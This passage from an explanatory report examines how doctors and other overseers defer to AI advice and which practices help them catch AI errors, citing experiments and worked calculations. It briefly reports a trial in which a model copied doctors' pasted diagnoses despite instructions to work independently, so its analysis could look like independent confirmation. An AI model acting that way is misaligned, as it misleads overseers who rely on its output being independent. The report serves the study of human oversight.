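People may also defer because disagreeing is risky for them, even if they trust themselves more than the system, and more self-confidence wouldn't remove that risk. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom didn't consider tools that predict reoffending particularly reliable but still preferred to use them, because doing so reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions. In the United States, doctors who prescribe outside the recommendations of a program called NarxCare risk being flagged as overprescribers, which could harm their reputation or even lead to the loss of their licence.

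A doctor can be blamed for following wrong advice or for rejecting correct advice. In the earlier example, a radiologist who disagrees with the program and feels sure is right 68% of the time, so if both errors do equal harm, her patients are better off when she overrides it. She has a 32% chance of rejecting correct advice if she overrides the program and a 68% chance of following wrong advice if she defers to it. If the penalty for rejecting correct advice is more than about 2.1 times the penalty for following wrong advice, she protects herself by deferring, even though she is probably right. Doubling both penalties would not change that choice.

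The first mistake could well expose her to more liability. Once most hospitals use a program, following it may look like what any reasonable professional would do, and a patient's lawyer can show a court the warning that a doctor dismissed. This applies mainly to spots the program has marked. If the radiologist sees a spot it hasn't marked, overriding it means ordering another test, and a needless test is much less likely to lead to a lawsuit than a missed cancer. Fear of liability should therefore make doctors slower to dismiss a program's marks and quicker to investigate spots it hasn't marked. The British readers did the opposite with AI, dismissing more false marks and missing more unmarked cancers, but they were in an experiment where no patient could sue them.

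It is often unclear who else would share the blame. Sánchez contrasts a diagnosis by an identified, licensed doctor with one made using AI, where accountability spreads across developers, deployers and users. Gaube and colleagues worry that the individual overseer will become the scapegoat. Both can happen in the same case, because the overseer's name is on the decision while the AI's error may come from another company's training data.

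Accountability can also make people check more carefully. Jovchevski and colleagues describe research by Skitka and others in which people followed fewer wrong cues and missed fewer problems the system hadn't flagged when they had to answer for their overall performance or accuracy. Making them answer for a separate part of the task didn't help. A hospital that makes doctors justify every override, but never asks why they accepted an output, holds them accountable for disagreeing with the AI rather than for their accuracy.

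## Practices meant to keep overseers able to disagree

Besides deciding who gets the blame, employers and designers can influence how people check an AI by changing the work itself, such as when people see the AI's answer or how often they work without it. Researchers have tested most of these practices in a single session, often an hour or less. Such tests can reveal a change in behaviour, but none shows that a practice preserves skill over months.

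| Practice | What it should protect | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recording one's own judgment before seeing the AI's | Unaided skill, and a judgment to compare with the AI's | Single sessions, mixed results |
| Regular work without AI | Unaided skill and self-confidence | Indirect evidence over months, which conflicts |
| Explanations | Calibration | Single sessions, often with more agreement but no better error detection |
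| AI that abstains when unsure | Calibration, and some unaided skill | One 15-minute experiment, with correct advice only |
| Warnings about doubtful outputs | Calibration and readiness to override | Very little |
| Planted errors | Nothing directly, but they measure how many errors people catch | Proposals, and practice in other fields |

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A radiologist who records her reading before she sees the AI program's marks has to read the whole scan herself, which gives her practice. Her employer can also learn from the record. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a 2026 review, recommends keeping the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, and counting how often a right decision was changed to a wrong one as well as how often a wrong one was corrected.

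Psychologists call a step like this a cognitive forcing function because it interrupts quick, habitual thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, which use checklists and deliberate pauses for the same purpose.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos ran an influential early test with AI advice. They showed 199 Americans pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

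| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Answering first, clicking or waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing designs recovered a little under half of the performance people lost on meals where the AI was wrong, without lowering overall accuracy. But people still did much worse on those meals than they would have alone. The three designs also didn't differ detectably, so the experiment can't show that answering first works better than a 30-second delay.

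A common objection to forcing designs is that users dislike them. Participants in this experiment found them more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale), but were about as willing to use them often (3.62 versus 3.78, a difference that could be chance). Liking and trusting the system was associated with worse performance, so a hospital that chose software by user satisfaction might get software that its staff perform worse with.

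Later tests are less encouraging. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants recorded their reading of X-rays before seeing the AI's verdict and a heatmap. Correct feedback then raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, but wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8 points, and by 9.6 points among students. The doctors in Chanda's study also answered first and still gave up some correct answers when the model contradicted them. Recording a judgment first ensures that people form one, but they may still abandon it when the AI disagrees.

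People may also put less effort into a first answer when they know a second opinion is coming, as the kidney specialists may have done. The practice would then do less to preserve skill.

The trial by Everett and colleagues directly compared doctors who saw the AI's analysis first with doctors who made their own judgment first. Those who saw the analysis first scored 3 points higher overall, a difference that could be due to chance. They scored 8.9 points higher (95% interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient. Judging first may have made doctors hold on to their own answers, which is a disadvantage when the AI's advice is good. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial can't show which order would have helped doctors catch them.

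The trial also exposed a flaw in the design. Doctors who judged first pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the model tended to copy them despite instructions to work independently. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the model's analysis 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, and 3% of the time when the model had gone first. A doctor could mistake such an analysis for independent confirmation. Software can avoid this by storing the doctor's answer where the model can't read it.

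Judging first took these doctors about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half excluding six who didn't follow the instructions. They didn't seem to mind, since 98% said they enjoyed working with the tool, but people who volunteer for a study of AI probably like AI more than most people do.

### Regular work without AI

*Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026) proposes that doctors do some cases without AI, much as pilots fly some flights by hand. The group includes eye specialists in London and members of Lufthansa's flight safety department. They suggest a minimum amount of unaided practice, "surprise breaks" from AI, and simulations in which the AI fails. Trainees might have to reach basic competence before they get access to AI.

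Ong and colleagues also want hospitals to measure how well clinicians perform without AI, and point out that medicine seldom tests doctors once they have passed their specialty exams. An exception is Britain's screening programme for diabetic eye disease, which regularly tests the people who grade its images. They call the loss of skill predictable and reversible if organisations act on it, but their article is a proposal and has no data on outcomes. There is also little direct evidence from airlines that pilots' manual practice works.

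The closest evidence spanning months comes from studies with other aims, and it conflicts. Radiologists in MASAI worked without AI in about half of their sessions, and the detection rate in those sessions hardly changed during the trial. The Polish endoscopists did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI in the later period, yet their unaided detection rate fell. If AI caused that fall, working without AI almost half the time did not prevent it. A quota of one unaided case in ten would then seem unlikely to do better, unless clinicians treated those cases as deliberate practice and got feedback on their accuracy.

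Switching the AI off also doesn't guarantee independent judgment. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) describes an experiment by Vicente and Matute in which people classified medical images with help from a biased AI. When they later worked without it, they still made more errors than people who had never used it. People practising without the AI could therefore keep repeating its mistakes unless they find out which of their answers were right.

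Reading mammograms without AI may harm some patients. In the earlier invented example, readers caught 80 of 100 cancers with AI and 74 without it. If they read a tenth of all mammograms without AI, they would miss about 0.6 more cancers in every 100. A hospital could avoid this by running the program on those mammograms afterwards and rechecking any disagreement, but that would take extra time.

Ordinary unaided work is also a poor test of skill when the condition is rare. If 60 in 10,000 mammograms show cancer, a radiologist who reads 5,000 a year will read about 30 that do. If she reads a tenth of her mammograms unaided, only about three of those will show cancer, too few to tell whether she is getting worse. She would need a separate test with known cancers. Even with 50 of them, a score of 80% would be compatible with a true catch rate from about 67% to 89%.

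Buijsman and colleagues prefer to build unaided work into the job by giving the person and the AI separate tasks. Their example is a Swedish trial by Dembrower and colleagues in which AI replaced one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram. The remaining radiologist read without seeing the AI's result and so got full practice on every case. According to *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, replacing one radiologist halved the number of independent readings by radiologists and preserved cancer detection. But 38% more cases went to arbitration, where radiologists settle disagreements between the two readings.

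This arrangement suits tasks that two readers can do in parallel, but it works less well for programming, because a developer who wrote all the code separately would gain little from an agent. Buijsman and colleagues suggest regular independent exercises for such work, but they knew of no results on whether such AI-specific training helps.

### Explanations that increase agreement

Explanations are supposed to improve calibration by letting people see whether the AI had good reasons. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were correct.

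*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) separates these two effects. Its participants got advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw only its overall recommendation, while others also saw separate advice based on each kind of data, written explanations, or both. The researchers measured how often people responded appropriately, by following correct advice or overriding wrong advice.

| What people saw | Appropriate decisions |
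| --- | --- |
| Overall advice | 61.8% |
| With separate advice for each kind of data | 63.1% |
| With explanations | 63.9% |
| With both | 66.9% |

The apparent benefit of the extra information came from people following the AI more often, when 75% of its advice was right. They had not become any better at telling right advice from wrong. Someone who accepts 70% of the advice at random will act appropriately 60% of the time, because they accept 70% of the correct advice and reject 30% of the wrong advice. If an explanation persuades them to accept 80%, again at random, they will act appropriately 65% of the time but catch fewer of the AI's errors. Someone who accepted everything would act appropriately 75% of the time, more than any group in the experiment, and catch no errors at all.

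A hospital that measured only overall accuracy would therefore conclude that explanations had made its staff better overseers. To check this, it would need to count separately how often staff accepted right advice and how often they accepted wrong advice.

In *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) found situations in which explanations made people less likely to follow wrong advice. They argue that people choose strategically whether to engage with an explanation. If they are right, an explanation should work best when checking it takes much less effort than doing the task alone. A route drawn through a maze, for instance, is much easier to check than a written case for a diagnosis.

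The content of an explanation also matters. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* reports that explanations based on similar examples improved people's decisions, while displays of how much each feature influenced the AI did not. People using language models became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a source to check or noticed an inconsistency. But a source only helps a reader who can judge it, and the doctors in Chanda's study often gave up correct answers when a citation merely seemed to support a different one.

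### AI that sometimes gives no advice

An AI could also abstain when it is unsure and leave the decision to the overseer. This leaves the question open, whereas marking nothing on a mammogram suggests that the image is normal.

Suppose the program in the earlier example, which is right on about 95% of 10,000 scans, can identify 1,000 doubtful scans that include 250 of its 500 errors. If it abstains on those, the radiologist reads them without help and gets some practice. The program's advice to her then contains 250 errors instead of 500. But the program is right on about 97% of the other 9,000 scans, so she has less reason to suspect an error there and needs stronger grounds to overrule it. If she is still right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the threshold ratio rises from 4.75 to 8.75.

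Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how people react to an AI that sometimes withholds advice. In the study, 455 people made eight decisions about personal finance, such as how to invest or which debt to pay first. They chose an option, saw the AI's message, and could then change their choice. For about half of them, the AI gave no advice on two of the decisions. Everyone got advice on the last two, and the researchers measured how often people switched to the option the AI recommended.

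| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who rated their financial skill highest | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The 115 people in the top row are labeled experts based on self-ratings. The accuracy of people's first answers didn't predict how they responded to abstention. The small drop among everyone else could be due to chance.

Among the self-rated experts, abstention seems to have prevented a decline in receptiveness to advice rather than increased it. When their initial answer was wrong, those who always got advice accepted it 57% of the time at first and 41% later, even though the advice was always sound. Those whose AI had abstained went from 61% to 67%. They also found the work less mentally demanding, perhaps because they had fewer recommendations to weigh against their own opinions. But the lower mental demand accounted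 for only about 2 percentage points of extra acceptance, so it doesn't explain most of the difference.

The result could be good or bad for oversight. All of the AI's advice was correct, so accepting more of it could do no harm. If some of it had been wrong, confident people who had become more receptive might have caught fewer errors. Abstention didn't detectably change their confidence in their own first answers, so they could have become easier to mislead without losing self-confidence.

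The AI also abstained at random, whereas a useful system would abstain when it was likely to be wrong. Ong and colleagues compare such a system to automatic landing systems, whose manufacturers specify the strongest crosswind in which pilots may use them. They consider it an open question whether engineers can give generative AI similarly clear limits.

### Showing reasons to doubt

An interface can display a doubtful answer with a warning instead of withholding it. Buijsman and colleagues recommend this because AI systems seldom show signs that they are failing, so people don't know when to stop relying on them and start thinking. An MRI machine is easier to supervise because radiologists know that a patient who breathes at the wrong moment will spoil the image.

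One proposal is for the interface to show two kinds of information. It could warn that a case is unlike those the AI learned from, which makes the AI's output less reliable. It could also point to evidence the AI ignored. NarxCare, for example, uses records of people's medicine purchases to estimate whether they might be addicted to opioids, and those records can include painkillers bought for a pet. If the screen highlighted prescriptions from a vet, a doctor would have a specific reason to question a warning about her patient.

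Such warnings could greatly improve an overseer's calibration. Suppose that instead of abstaining on the 1,000 doubtful scans, the program shows its answers with a warning. It is right on 75% of them and the radiologist, as before, on 80%. If she disagrees with it on one of these scans and knows nothing else, she is more likely to be right, so she should keep her own reading. Without the warning, she would have had good reason to defer.

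Half of the program's errors would still carry no warning, and she might take a missing warning as reassurance, as mammogram readers did with missing marks. People can also overlook a warning, as the Asiana pilots did when HOLD appeared on their displays in a green box. They also stop responding to warnings that are frequent and mostly unnecessary. *Who Does What?* mentions this "alert fatigue" among doctors and cites research in which forcing designs made automation bias worse.

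Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal still lacks evidence. Buçinca's experiment tested something similar by showing some people the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever it was unsure. They did not do detectably better than people who saw only the explanation. But this result may not apply to more specific warnings, such as a note about a pet's prescription, which give people something to investigate in a way that a percentage does not.

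### Testing overseers with planted errors

An employer can adopt all of these practices and still not know whether its overseers catch errors. One way to find out is to give them deliberately flawed AI suggestions. *The extended hollowed mind* proposes measuring how often people correct such suggestions and how much time and effort they spend on checking. Airport security already uses a similar method, in which software adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags to test whether screeners notice them.

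Suppose a hospital gives an overseer 200 cases and plants 20 errors among the AI's answers. She catches 12 of them (60%) and wrongly overturns 9 of the 180 correct answers (5%), so 57% of her overrides are right. In ordinary work, the AI is wrong in only 2% of cases. At the same rates, in 1,000 ordinary cases she would catch 12 of 20 errors and wrongly overturn 49 of 980 correct answers, so only about 20% of her overrides would be right.

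| | Test of 200 cases | 1,000 ordinary cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI errors | 20 | 20 |
| Errors she catches | 12 | 12 |
| Correct answers she overturns | 9 | 49 |
| Share of her overrides that are right | 57% | 20% |
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 90% | 98% |
| Accuracy if her decision is final | 91.5% | 94.3% |

She improves on the AI in the test, but in ordinary work she catches the same 12 errors and adds 49 of her own. At these rates, her overrides improve accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than about 7.7% of cases. Letting her overrule the AI is still worthwhile if an error she catches is at least about four times as harmful as one she introduces.

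The hospital could have a second person review each of her overrides, rather than ignoring them or giving her the final word. In the 1,000 ordinary cases, that means 61 reviews. If the second reviewer is right 90% of the time, independently of the overseer, they will confirm about 11 of her 12 corrections and about 5 of her 49 mistakes. About 14 wrong answers would then remain, compared with 20 from the AI alone. If the second reviewer is right only 80% of the time, about 20 would remain, and the hospital would have paid for 61 reviews without any gain.

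A second review helps only if the reviewer is willing to disagree with the AI. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* provides some encouraging evidence. When the first reading of a mammogram was wrong, the odds that the second reader would reach the right decision were about twice as high if the first reader was an AI rather than a person. But final accuracy was lower with the AI as first reader (80.8%, against 85.0% with a person) because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen setting.

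The overseer caught 60% of the errors in the test, but she would probably catch fewer in ordinary work. One answer in ten was wrong in the test, while normally only one in fifty is. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health care quality, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when an AI rarely makes mistakes, and then miss the few it does make. The overseer may also have guessed that she was being tested. And an error that a colleague invented could be easier to spot than a real one, since the cases an AI gets wrong are often hard for people as well. If she is less suspicious in ordinary work, she might also overturn fewer correct answers.

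Twenty planted errors are also too few for a precise estimate. Catching 12 of them is compatible with a true detection rate of about 39% to 78%. Planting more would improve the estimate but make the test even less like ordinary work. A hospital could instead plant errors rarely, over many months of routine cases, using the AI's own past mistakes. The software would have to reveal and correct each planted error before it affected a patient. Staff would also need to know that such tests happen, and knowing this might make them more alert.

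A planted-error test is more informative if the overseer also does equally difficult cases without the AI's answers. If she does badly on those too, she lacks the skill and needs training. If she does well alone but misses the errors when working with the AI, as the NHS mammogram readers often did, she is either searching less carefully or deferring to the AI. Asking how sure she is of each judgment would help distinguish these two causes and would also show whether her confidence matches her accuracy. A hospital could repeat the test every few months with groups who follow different practices to find out which practices keep people able to catch errors.
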